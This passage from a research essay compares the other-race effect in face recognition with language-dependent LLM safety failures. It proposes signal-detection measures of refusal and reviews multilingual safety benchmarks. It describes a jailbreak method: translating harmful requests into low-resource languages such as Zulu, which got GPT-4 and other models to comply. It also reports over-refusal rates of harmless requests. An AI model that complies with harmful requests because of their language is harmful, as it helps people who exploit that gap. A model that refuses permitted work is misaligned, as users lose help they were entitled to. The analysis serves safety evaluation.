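The advantage followed the training set, reversing when the set's composition was reversed. Many human studies fail to find this full crossover, which rules out easier photographs of one group as the explanation. It is less certain that the effect disappeared completely in the balanced network, because a test with 100 faces per group would usually miss a real gap of 0.16.

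Tian and colleagues then looked at the distances inside the original network, where White faces were more spread out than Asian or Black ones. Across individual faces, the network was more accurate at identifying those further from the average of all faces, as face space predicts (r = .58, or about a third of the variation in accuracy).

However, the spread of a group's faces does not simply depend on how many of them were in training. Black faces were the most tightly bunched, although the training set had about four times as many Black people as Asian people, and the network identified Black faces at least as well as Asian ones. The researchers reported the spread only for the original network, not for the retrained versions. An older experiment by Caldara and Abdi fills part of that gap. They trained simple networks on only White or only Asian faces, and in both cases the faces of the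 missing group were closer together.

### How the gap grows, and what balance does to it

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied exposure by training 1,224 networks on different numbers of photographs, all of White adults. Each network's training set had between two and 1,000 people, with between one and 300 photographs of each. The researchers then tested how well each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. The score was the chance that the network would rate a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

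| Photographs in training | White faces' advantage over Asian faces |
|---|---|
| under 10 | 0.016 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.073 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.175 |

The gap grew because the networks got much better with White faces and only a little better with Asian ones. They didn't lose any ability, unlike babies going through perceptual narrowing. Some of what a network learns from one group evidently carries over to another, but not enough to prevent the gap.

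Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found that equal exposure to racial groups did not make networks equally accurate on them. They trained networks on 89 mixtures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, always using 18 photographs of each of 5,000 people. A mixture with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group gave more even accuracy than an equal split, without lowering average accuracy. Training on African faces alone also gave more even accuracy than the equal split.

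More varied training seems to help on average. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022), accuracy was most uneven after training on a single race and least uneven after training on all races. But that paper also points to differences in image quality, and Gwilliam and colleagues found that the Asian and Indian faces in their training set filled more of the picture than those in the test set. A group's share of the training data is therefore only a rough guide to how well a network will do with that group. Performance also depends on how much of what the network learns from other groups carries over, and on how closely the training images resemble the test images.

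### What the learner has to do with the faces

The training task matters as well. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained to identify individuals with networks trained to classify objects. They also trained some of the object networks to detect faces without identifying them, using as many faces as the identification networks had seen. Only the identification networks did worse with less familiar races.

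In *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*, Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) found something similar in people. Earlier training studies used real racial groups, about which participants already had experience and feelings, so this one used computer-generated faces of "alien" races, with as much variation between individuals as human groups have. Participants received one of three kinds of training, assigned at random. Some learned to name 25 individuals from one race, some learned only to say whether a face belonged to another race, and the rest did both, with a different race for each task. All then took a memory test.

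People trained in both ways became better at recognising faces from the race whose members they had learned to name, and worse at recognising faces from the race they had only learned to categorise. Because the researchers invented the races and assigned the training at random, this is direct evidence that experience can cause the pattern in humans. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how much of the everyday effect such learning could explain. The result also goes against the simplest version of the exposure account, because practice with many faces from the second race made participants worse at telling them apart.

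Soto and Martin (2026), in *Independent Control of Race and Identity Information*, used similar computer-generated faces to test whether racial appearance itself makes individual faces harder to remember. They gave the same set of individual features to faces with Caucasian, Asian, African and alien structure. Participants showed no other-race effect in memory, though they kept their usual advantage in classifying other-race faces by race. Noticing race evidently doesn't have to impair memory for the individual. The result also fits the idea that people have trouble remembering faces from other groups because they haven't learned how individuals in those groups vary. In this study, individuals varied in the same ways in every group, so participants had no new kinds of variation to learn.

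### Where networks and people differ

Not every network with a skewed training set shows the effect. Ritchie, Cartledge and Kramer (2023), in *Investigating the other race effect*, tested a 29-layer network whose training set was 84.7% White, almost as skewed as VGG-Face's. The network matched photographs of both Black and White people extremely well, with no sign of an advantage for White faces. Among the human participants, White people matched both groups' faces equally well, while Black people did better with Black faces.

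This network's training set had 7,485 people, of whom 15.3%, or about 1,145, were not White. That is roughly four times as many as Tian and colleagues counted for VGG-Face. Perhaps a network needs enough examples of a group, whatever their share of the total. That would matter for languages, since a tiny share of a very large collection can still be a lot of text.

The test may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, because a network that gets nearly everything right has little room to do worse with one group. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cavazos and colleagues, in which recent algorithms did very well with both groups tested but showed a larger other-race effect on harder items. A strong network may therefore do worse with one group only when the faces are difficult to tell apart.

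A network can show the effect without showing it in the same way people do. Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, gave VGG-Face the pairs of photographs from the matching task described in the previous section. It did best with White faces, next best with Black faces and worst with Asian faces, in line with their shares of its training set. The researchers then compared how similar the network's representations of each pair were with how many people had judged the pair to be the same man. The network predicted both Asian and White participants' answers best for White faces.

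If VGG-Face resembled a White observer, it should have been about as good at predicting White people's judgments of Asian faces, including their mistakes, but it was significantly worse. The network and White observers both have trouble with Asian faces, but they seem to confuse different pairs. The brain scans in the same paper were inconclusive. The response of face-sensitive areas drops when the same face appears repeatedly, and Wang and colleagues expected a bigger drop for own-race faces, but its size didn't depend on the participant's race. In two of four areas, however, people of the same race had more similar patterns of activity when they looked at own-race faces.

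Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, found that six commercial networks outperformed typical people at matching faces but gave less weight to apparent race. The networks matched two photographs even after the researchers had altered one to look like a person of a different race or sex, which people would not do. The most accurate networks did this most often.

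A model that does well overall can still do worse for some groups. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of people's eyes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text, and asked it to choose which of four words described what each person was thinking or feeling. With upright photographs, it chose the right word more often than the human participants did. But it was more accurate with White faces than with non-White ones, while the 400 human participants showed no overall difference. The photographs first appeared online after GPT-4o's training data ended, so it can't have memorised the answers.

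That result has two weaknesses as evidence about exposure. The researchers did not control GPT-4o's training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many faces of each group it included. Also, Strachan and colleagues ran the test 200 times, but the model tended to repeat the same mistakes. A few problematic photographs could therefore account for much of the gap, and 200 runs of one model provide far less evidence than 200 people would.

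### From naming faces to judging requests

Step 2 of the argument by analogy is that networks learn in a relevantly similar way to people. For faces, Tian and colleagues have shown that unequal exposure can be enough to make a system with no group loyalties better at telling apart faces from one group than from another. Guy and colleagues add that this doesn't make exposure the only cause in humans. It also doesn't mean that every network will have the problem, since a capable one may have had enough examples of the rarer group, or may fail only on the hardest cases.

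Nearly all these experiments tested telling individuals apart, which a model doesn't need to do to refuse a request. It could represent two Lao requests for help with explosives almost identically and still refuse both. Similar representations cause trouble only if a request for explosives ends up close to, say, a question about fireworks safety. The face studies give some reason for optimism that a shortage of Lao text doesn't bring these two categories too close together, since VGG-Face separated Asian, Black and White faces well in its final layers despite its skewed training.

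## What the exposure account predicts about refusals

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to distinguish it from a harmless one, or it may have a higher threshold for refusing in Zulu than in English. The exposure account predicts the first kind of failure. A count of unsafe answers can't separate the two, but signal detection theory can, with the d′ and c measures used in face-memory tests.

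### Discrimination and readiness to refuse

The theory assumes that each request has a score for how harmful it looks to the model. The scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves, with the harmful curve centred higher. The model refuses when a score is above a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is zero at the midpoint, positive if the model needs a higher score to refuse, and negative if a lower score is enough.

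The formulas are the same as for faces. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2. The table gives an invented example, which assumes that the model gives an unsafe answer to every harmful request it doesn't refuse.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | .95 | .05 | 3.29 | 0 |
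| Language A | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Language B | .80 | .01 | 3.17 | 0.74 |

Languages A and B have the same unsafe-answer rate, 20%, but only A shows the loss of discrimination that the exposure account predicts. In B, the model separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well as in English but refuses less readily. The problem in B is much easier to fix, because moving the threshold to the midpoint would cut the unsafe-answer rate to about 6% and raise the over-refusal rate only from 1% to about 6%. In A, lowering the unsafe-answer rate to 6% the same way would mean refusing 46% of harmless requests.

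In real models, readiness to refuse can change separately from discriminability. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritized answering, and all 13 models showed a difference in that direction. Specifying when to refuse and what to do in doubtful cases lowered c further but left d′ at around 2.4. If a few sentences of instruction can shift c while d′ stays about the same, a change of language might too.

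The formulas can mislead when researchers compare languages, because Gupta and Tanwisuth count any reply to a harmful request other than a refusal as a miss. If a model misreads a Lao request for explosives as one about cooking and answers it, its d′ falls although it did nothing dangerous.

The number of requests also affects d′. Because z is infinite for 0% and 100%, the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing. With this correction, a model that made no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests would have a d′ of 3.57, while one that made no mistakes on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests would have a d′ of 6.02. A fair comparison therefore needs the same set of requests in each language.

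Both formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the threshold alone will change the calculated d′. To avoid this problem, one could test each language under several system prompts, from permissive to cautious, and plot H against F. If the points for Zulu and English lie on the same curve, the model differs between the two languages only in its criterion.

### The criterion in face memory

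The other-race effect is mainly a reduced ability to tell previously seen faces from new ones. Singh objects to the name "own-race bias" because the effect is a change in sensitivity, not bias. People are also more ready to call other-race faces "old" (already seen), but this shift in criterion was only 0.30 standard deviations in Meissner and Brigham's analysis and accounted for 1% of the variability. The shift was larger when the test used new photographs of the same people (0.53) than when it reused the original photographs (0.14), and it grew with the delay before the test.

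The two measures don't always change together. In *Differences in Looking at Own- and Other-Race Faces Are Subtle and Analysis-Dependent*, White participants were worse at discriminating Chinese faces than White ones, but about as good with African faces as with White ones. They were also more cautious about calling White faces "old".

Guilbert, Kinoshita and Curby (2023), in *The other-race effect in face recognition*, tried to change the criterion directly. They showed White participants faces with coloured borders and told them that one colour meant a 25% chance that they had seen the face earlier and the other a 75% chance. Participants adjusted their criterion to the borders, but by the same amount for Black and White faces, even in a second experiment where the borders carried no real information. Guilbert and colleagues concluded that the readiness to say "old" to other-race faces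 probably arises when people first take in the face, before they decide how to respond.

That would fit a memory model by McClelland and Chappell, which Meissner and Brigham use to explain their result. In that model, the threshold stays fixed. Experience changes how familiar old and new faces feel, which moves the curves, and c changes because it measures the threshold's position relative to them. Something similar may happen with refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that harmful requests in low-resource languages got lower internal harmfulness scores in three models, though the scores still separated them from harmless ones. A lack of exposure could therefore also produce the pattern in language B without reducing discrimination. That pattern would count against the exposure account as this comparison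 defines it, but it would not rule out every effect of exposure.

### Which errors should increase

A loss of discrimination has to produce more errors of some kind, but the exposure account doesn't determine which. Suppose the curves in the English example move to half their original distance apart and the threshold stays where it was. The result depends on which curve moves:

| What changes | H | F | d′ |
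|---|---|---|---|
| Both curves move equally towards the threshold | .79 | .21 | 1.64 |
| Harmful requests look less harmful | .50 | .05 | 1.64 |
| Harmless requests look more harmful | .95 | .50 | 1.64 |

In the second row all the extra errors are unsafe answers, and in the third they are all over-refusals. We can't tell from face studies which to expect. People too readily judge other-race faces to be "old" (seen before), but there is no reason to equate "old" with a refusal rather than with an answer.

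How a model fails in a language it knows poorly probably depends on what training taught it to do when unsure. A weak grasp of Zulu should lead to unsafe answers if the model learned to answer unless it detects harm, and to over-refusal if it learned to refuse anything doubtful. Models do seem to differ. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that GPT models often had their highest unsafe-answer rates in Swahili or Javanese, while xAI's Grok had its highest in English. Grok's result would contradict the exposure account only if its over-refusals in other languages didn't rise enough to offset the drop in unsafe answers.

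### Prediction 1: discrimination falls as exposure falls

The exposure account predicts that d′ will be lower in languages with little training text than in English on the same requests. The harmful and harmless requests have to be hard to tell apart, because an easy test could miss the difference. Babies could hear clear vowel contrasts without practice, and a strong face network showed no gap on an easy test. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses the same formulas to score models' predictions of their own refusals, and it grades requests on five levels of harm. Requests from the middle of such a scale would be more informative than requests for bomb recipes or cake recipes. The prediction would fail if a test large enough to detect a difference found about the same d′ in English and Zulu on those mid-scale requests.

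Poor comprehension could produce the same fall. A model that can't understand a Zulu sentence will miss the harm in it. Comprehension itself depends on text exposure, so this explanation competes only with the idea that the model has particular trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Poor comprehension also makes unsafe-answer rates misleading. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the multilingual model Aya 101 looked much safer in Yoruba than in English because it understood so little Yoruba. To control for comprehension, researchers could ask a model to translate each request into English, then calculate d′ only for the requests it translated correctly.

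*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests a broader version of this rival explanation. Across 100 combinations of ten models and ten languages, models gave fewer unsafe answers where they scored better on general knowledge questions (r = −.47). Once the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −.03. That suggests general ability isn't the whole explanation. But removing the language averages also removes any difference between languages that all ten models share, such as having seen less Spanish than English, so the result is weak evidence about exposure.

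### Prediction 2: the fall is graded

d′ should fall further with each large drop in exposure, as it did in the face networks, where the gap widened with training. The prediction would look doubtful if languages with a hundred times as much text as others had no higher d′, or if d′ dropped outside English but then stayed level as exposure fell further.

A single drop in d′ from English to all other languages, however, would fit a shortage of safety exposure. If all of a model's safety examples are in English, German and Zulu both have none. Any difference in d′ between them would have to come from something else, and text exposure is the obvious candidate. The pattern of decline in d′ across languages could therefore help to separate the effects of the two kinds of exposure.

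Aziz and colleagues sort 23 languages into three groups by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much training text. High-resource languages have more than 1%, medium-resource languages 0.1 to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. This share measures text exposure more directly than Joshi and colleagues' classes do, but it is still an indirect measure. The group averages can also fall steadily even when the individual languages don't follow that trend, so a proper test would plot every language.

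Machine translation is the main rival explanation, because its quality also tends to be lower for languages with less text. If a mistranslated request has lost its harmful meaning, the model can't be expected to refuse it. Tokenization is another possible explanation. Tokenizers usually break words in rarer languages into more pieces, which may make the text harder for a model to process regardless of how much of it the model has seen.

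### Prediction 3: languages close to well-covered ones are protected

If two languages have equally little text, the model should have a higher d′ for the one that resembles a well-covered language, because more of what it has learned will carry over. Some evidence for this comes from voice recognition. In *Multiple levels of linguistic and paralinguistic features contribute to voice recognition*, Zarate, Tian and colleagues (2015) taught 16 English speakers who knew no German or Mandarin to recognise five men's voices from coughs and similar sounds, Mandarin words, German words, made-up English-like words and real English. The same five men made all the recordings.

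Listeners chose among five voices, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They identified 33.4% correctly from coughs and similar sounds and 58.9% from Mandarin. Accuracy rose steadily from Mandarin through German to the English-like words. Listeners recognised the voices equally well in new and practised German words, but did worse with new Mandarin words than with practised ones. The direct comparison between German and Mandarin is weak, though, because accuracy was significantly higher for German only among listeners who heard Mandarin early in the experiment.

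*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. All four languages have plenty of text, so this result can't show whether a language with little text would also be safer because of a related one.

Basque and Galician would make a better pair. Both are spoken in northern Spain, but Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, while Basque has no known living relatives. If a model had seen equal amounts of each and discriminated no better in Galician, that would count against the prediction. A better result in Galician could still have another cause. Translation systems also benefit from related languages, so the Galician requests might be better translations.

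### Prediction 4: a model trained mainly on another language shows the reverse gap

A model trained mostly on Mandarin should have a higher d′ in Mandarin than in English. People can show this kind of reversal. Wong and colleagues cite a study in which Korean adults adopted by European families between the ages of four and nine recognised White faces better than Korean ones.

Even a partial reversal would support the exposure account. Suppose an English-trained model has a d′ of 3.2 in English and 2.4 in Mandarin, while a Mandarin-trained model has 2.9 and 2.7. Both do better in English, perhaps because the English requests are clearer. But the gap is 0.8 in the English-trained model and only 0.2 in the Mandarin-trained one, and clearer requests can't explain that difference because both models received the same requests. The prediction would fail if the gap were just as large in the Mandarin-trained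 model.

Researchers would have to choose which models to compare by the text each one learned from, because the developer's country is a poor guide. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) tested six Chinese and four Western open models on 21 language varieties. The Chinese models were better in Mandarin, but otherwise the two groups did well and badly in much the same languages.

Even a full reversal might reflect developers' priorities rather than exposure. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), which tests safety in longer conversations, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was among the best in Chinese. Its developers may have given it more Chinese text, or they may have checked and rewarded safe behaviour more carefully in the language most of their users speak. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare models that differ in pretraining but have the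 same safety training.

### Prediction 5: added exposure narrows the gap

If researchers train a model on more Zulu text, its d′ in Zulu should move towards its d′ in English. This is the most direct test because the researchers control the exposure, and controlled practice also gave the strongest results in studies of contact and face recognition. To rule out a general improvement, they should track a second language for which they add no text. The prediction fails if d′ in Zulu does not rise, or rises no more than in the second language.

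A change in the criterion could also explain why unsafe answers become rarer after safety training. A model trained on many examples of refusals in Zulu may simply learn to refuse more in Zulu, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers can detect this only if they also test harmless requests. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) did so after training models for safety across languages, and found no excessive refusal.

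The kind of exposure also matters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training safe models on a new language weakened their safety, even though the added data was harmless. More text may teach a model to answer fluently in a language before it has learned what to refuse in that language. This result is evidence against the simplest version of the exposure account, in which any additional experience should help, unless the lost safety turns out to be a change in criterion.

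## Unsafe answers and over-refusals measured across languages

Most multilingual safety tests report only unsafe answers, so they can show whether safety differs between languages but can't distinguish a loss of discrimination from a change in the criterion. The first tests found a large gap, which was wider for languages that are rarer online. By 2026 this was the standard view. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues concludes that safety guarantees remain "significantly weaker" in low-resource languages, though newer models fit that view only partly.

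### The tests that set the expectation

Three papers from October 2023 did most to establish that AI safety varies by language. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first machine-translated 15 harmful requests into 30 languages and gave them to ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT answered unsafely about 11% of the time in the languages with the most web text and 55% in those with the least. For the main test, they had native speakers translate 315 requests into nine languages, three each with high, medium and low amounts of web text.

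| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Much of ChatGPT's seemingly smooth rise comes from Bengali, where its rate was 28.3%. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged 8.3%, which is lower than the medium-resource group's rate. GPT-4's rise doesn't depend on Bengali, since the other two languages still averaged 8.9%.

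The best-known figure comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and judged GPT-4's replies by hand. In English, under 1% of the replies were harmful. They report 79% for low-resource languages, which Lemofouet and colleagues repeat as the success rate of simply translating a request. But that figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of four languages. The individual rates were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani, an average of 35%. If failures in the four languages were unrelated, these rates would combine to 84%, close to the reported 79%, so largely different requests got through in different languages.

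The lower rates in Hmong and Guarani don't mean that GPT-4 was more careful in them, because about two-thirds of its replies in each were neither harmful nor refusals. In those replies, it wrote nonsense, misread the request, or translated it into English instead of answering. GPT-4 looked safer in Hmong only because it could hardly use the language. It refused 5% of the requests in Hmong, compared with 17% in Zulu, and among replies that were either harmful or refusals, 86% were harmful in Hmong and 76% in Zulu.

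In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on XSafety, a set they built with 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages. On average, 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 22.9% in the other languages. ChatGPT's rate was 1.0% in English and 37.4% in Bengali. Japanese doesn't fit the expected order, since its average rate was 29.9% and German's was 15.2%, though both are in the top resource class. ChatGPT also graded most of the answers, and human checkers agreed with its verdicts 88.5% of the time, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

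### English and translated requests in 2026

Not all newer models show a gap, and in some it is reversed. In October 2026 Neuwinger and colleagues reported on eight open models in 60 languages, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. One English baseline uses the original requests word for word. The other uses English requests rebuilt from templates in the same way as the translated ones, which makes it the fairer comparison. They measured the over-refusal rate on harmless requests that share the same templates.

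The last two columns of the table show d′ and c, calculated from the translated and over-refusal rates. The calculation counts every reply that wasn't unsafe as a refusal, so any model that often replies with nonsense looks better than it should.

| Model | Unsafe, original English | Unsafe, English from templates | Unsafe, translated | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.46 | −0.42 |
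| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.58 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 3.13 | −1.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 3.04 | −0.10 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 2.78 | 0.30 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% | 2.75 | −0.70 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.74 | 0.25 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 2.55 | 0.00 |

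Olmo and the three models from the Swiss Apertus project gave more unsafe answers to translated requests, while Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma gave more to English ones. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, stayed under 1% in both cases. Llama's rate fell from 13.0% on the original English requests to 5.3% on the translated ones, which is the most striking result against the standard view. But much of that drop comes from rewriting the requests rather than translating them, since Llama's rate was already down to 8.0% on the rewritten English requests.

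A second set of 500 requests in 44 languages gave similar results for most models. Olmo's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.8% in the original English to 10.7% in translation, and Apertus-70B's rose from 3.2% to 14.2%. Llama was again slightly worse in English. Gemma's result was the reverse of its result on the first set. Its rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation, so whether Gemma is safer in English depends on which harmful requests it gets.

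### What d′ and c add

GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful requests, and Apertus-70B to 13.0%. Most of that difference comes from the criterion, because GPT-OSS refuses on very little evidence of harm (c = −1.09). This is also why it refused 31.8% of the harmless requests. It is only moderately better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ = 3.13, against 2.74 for Apertus). With GPT-OSS's criterion and its own d′, Apertus-70B would give unsafe answers to about 0.7% of harmful requests and refuse about 39% of harmless ones.

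The same pattern appears within the Apertus family. The newer Apertus-v1.5-8B had an unsafe-answer rate of 1.9%, compared with 13.0% for Apertus-70B, but their d′ is practically identical. The newer model's rate is lower because it refuses far more requests of every kind, including a quarter of the harmless ones.

These figures compare models rather than languages, because the over-refusal rate is averaged over all languages. Averaging over languages with different criteria also tends to make d′ look lower than it is in a typical language. The figures still allow a rough check of whether a model separates harmful from harmless requests better in English. If Olmo separated them equally well in English and in translation, with a d′ of 2.78 in both, it would have to refuse about 54% of harmless English requests to reach its 0.2% unsafe-answer rate in English. That seems unlikely, because its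 over-refusal rate averaged 4.6% across all languages. Olmo therefore probably separates them better in English, as the exposure account predicts.

It is still possible, though. A smaller Olmo 3 model refused 52.5% of the requests in OR-Bench, an English test whose requests look harmful but are meant to be harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about a fifth of those requests were actually harmful, but many of the refusals were still mistaken.

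The same calculation gives a very different result for Llama. If its d′ were 3.04 in English as well as in translation, its 8.0% unsafe-answer rate in English would correspond to an over-refusal rate of about 5%, compared with an average of 7.7% across all languages. A slightly greater tendency to answer in English would be enough to explain why Llama looks less safe there, so its result neither contradicts nor supports the exposure account.

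All this depends on the requests labelled "harmless" being harmless, and Neuwinger and colleagues have some evidence that many are not. They asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check the labels. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. The disputed requests often had a fictional or softened setting that some raters still found harmful.

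If 19% of the "harmless" requests are actually harmful, and GPT-OSS rightly refused all of those, its real over-refusal rate is about 16% and its d′ about 3.65. Apertus-70B refused only 5.3% of the "harmless" set, so it must have answered most of the mislabelled requests, and some of those answers may have been unsafe but not counted as unsafe. Correcting the labels would therefore probably lower its d′ and widen the gap between the two models.

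The doubtful labels were also spread unevenly across languages. Raters in English and German accepted all but two of the 160 labels they saw, while raters in the other nine languages accepted only about 53% of the harmless labels. With one or two raters per language, this gap could reflect who the raters were. But if it reflects the requests, a model could seem to over-refuse more outside English because more of the "harmless" requests there are harmful.

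### Which languages have the highest rates

An average over 59 languages can hide large differences between them. The test covers eight of the languages used earlier as examples of the resource classes, and the table gives the unsafe-answer rate for translated requests in each.

| Language | Resource class | Olmo | Llama | Gemma | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 8.8% |
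| Japanese | 5 | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Russian | 4 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Korean | 4 | 15.4% | 11.0% | 5.3% | 16.0% |
| Indonesian | 3 | 6.9% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| Ukrainian | 3 | 17.9% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Irish | 2 | 14.9% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 13.0% |
| Zulu | 2 | 15.2% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

Only Olmo and Gemma show much tendency to get worse down the table, and even their decline is irregular. Llama gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of requests in Dutch and 14.5% in Japanese, although Japanese is in the higher resource class. Apertus-70B was safer in Zulu than in German.

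Olmo's rates across all the languages suggest why the order is so loose. They are lowest in French (2.4%) and Spanish (2.5%) and highest in Albanian, Bengali and Greek (24 to 26%), but they drop to 15.2% in Zulu and 7.8% in Amharic. Olmo may be too weak in Amharic to write a useful harmful answer, as GPT-4 was in Hmong. If so, unsafe answers should peak in languages with a moderate amount of training text, where a model has seen enough to write well but few or no safety examples. Even then, discrimination (d′) could keep falling as exposure decreased, while the rate of usable harmful answers rose and then fell.

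The models with the lowest average rates come closer to what exposure would predict. GPT-OSS had a rate of 0.1% or less in German, French, Spanish and Chinese, but 2.3% in Amharic, 2.4% in Basque and 3.1% in Zulu. Qwen's highest rate, 1.2%, was also in Zulu. Apertus-v1.5-8B averaged 1.9%, but its rate was 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa, compared with 0.1% in German. Strong face-recognition networks may likewise show a gap only on hard items.

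The data include Basque and Galician, the pair suggested earlier as a test of whether a well-covered relative protects a language. All eight models gave fewer unsafe answers in Galician, which is close to Portuguese and Spanish. The rates in Galician and Basque were 4.8% and 18.2% for Olmo, 3.9% and 10.3% for Gemma, and 1.0% and 5.7% for Llama. Qwen's were almost equal. The exposure account predicts this direction, and the result is hard to attribute to one developer's habits. But the prediction was about d′ with equal amounts of text in each language, while the data give unsafe-answer rates and the amounts of text are unknown. The Galician requests may also be better translated.

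Most of the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed leave out the languages in which Olmo does worst. Chinese, French and Italian appear most often in the datasets, and Olmo's rates in those three are between 2% and 6%. Uralic languages appear in fewer than 11% of the datasets, and Olmo's rates are 21.9% in Hungarian, 20.4% in Estonian and 16.6% in Finnish.

### What a developer's own figures show

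Developers of commercial models publish safety results in system cards, which accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, those rates rose to 99.53% and 0.34%.

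These totals combine all seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of requests, a 5.33% unsafe-answer rate could mean 5.33% in every language, or 37% in one and zero in the other six. Results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, give some reason to think the rates are similar across languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card, reports "minimal differences" between the same seven languages, with an overall harmless-response rate of 97.84% and an over-refusal rate of 0.06%.

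Small differences would still not be strong evidence against the exposure account. All seven languages are in the top two resource classes, so none has as few resources as Zulu or Yoruba. Single-message requests like these are also mostly easy to classify. The website figures for Fable 5.1 give a d′ of about 5.3, well above anything in the open-model comparison, although both the requests and the models differ. GPT-OSS also shows almost no gap between German, French and Chinese, and its gap appears only in languages that Anthropic's test leaves out.

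### A small test in West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports much larger gaps for a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in January 2026 in English and four languages of Nigeria and its neighbours. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers and is almost absent from language datasets. Yoruba has the most text online of the four, so the highest and lowest refusal rates among them fit the exposure account.

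The test can't bear much weight. There were 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala comes to about three requests. A program identified refusals by looking for English phrases such as "cannot assist", which means that a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. And the English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages came with a cultural or historical setting. Faruna wanted to see whether the model responded to the intention behind a request or to its surface, but the comparison changes both the language and the framing, and either could account for the drop. (Faruna also defines a score for the share of English refusals lost in another language. By that definition Igala's score is 0.61. The paper gives 0.55, which is the plain difference between the two refusal rates.)

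Neuwinger and colleagues also tested Yoruba and Hausa, with far more requests than Faruna, and found unsafe-answer rates between 0.5% and 22% across eight models. The rates of 45% to 60% look more like a product of Faruna's method than of these languages, although non-refusal and unsafe compliance are different measures and Gemini 2.5 Flash was not one of the eight models.

### Agreement with the user in 38 languages

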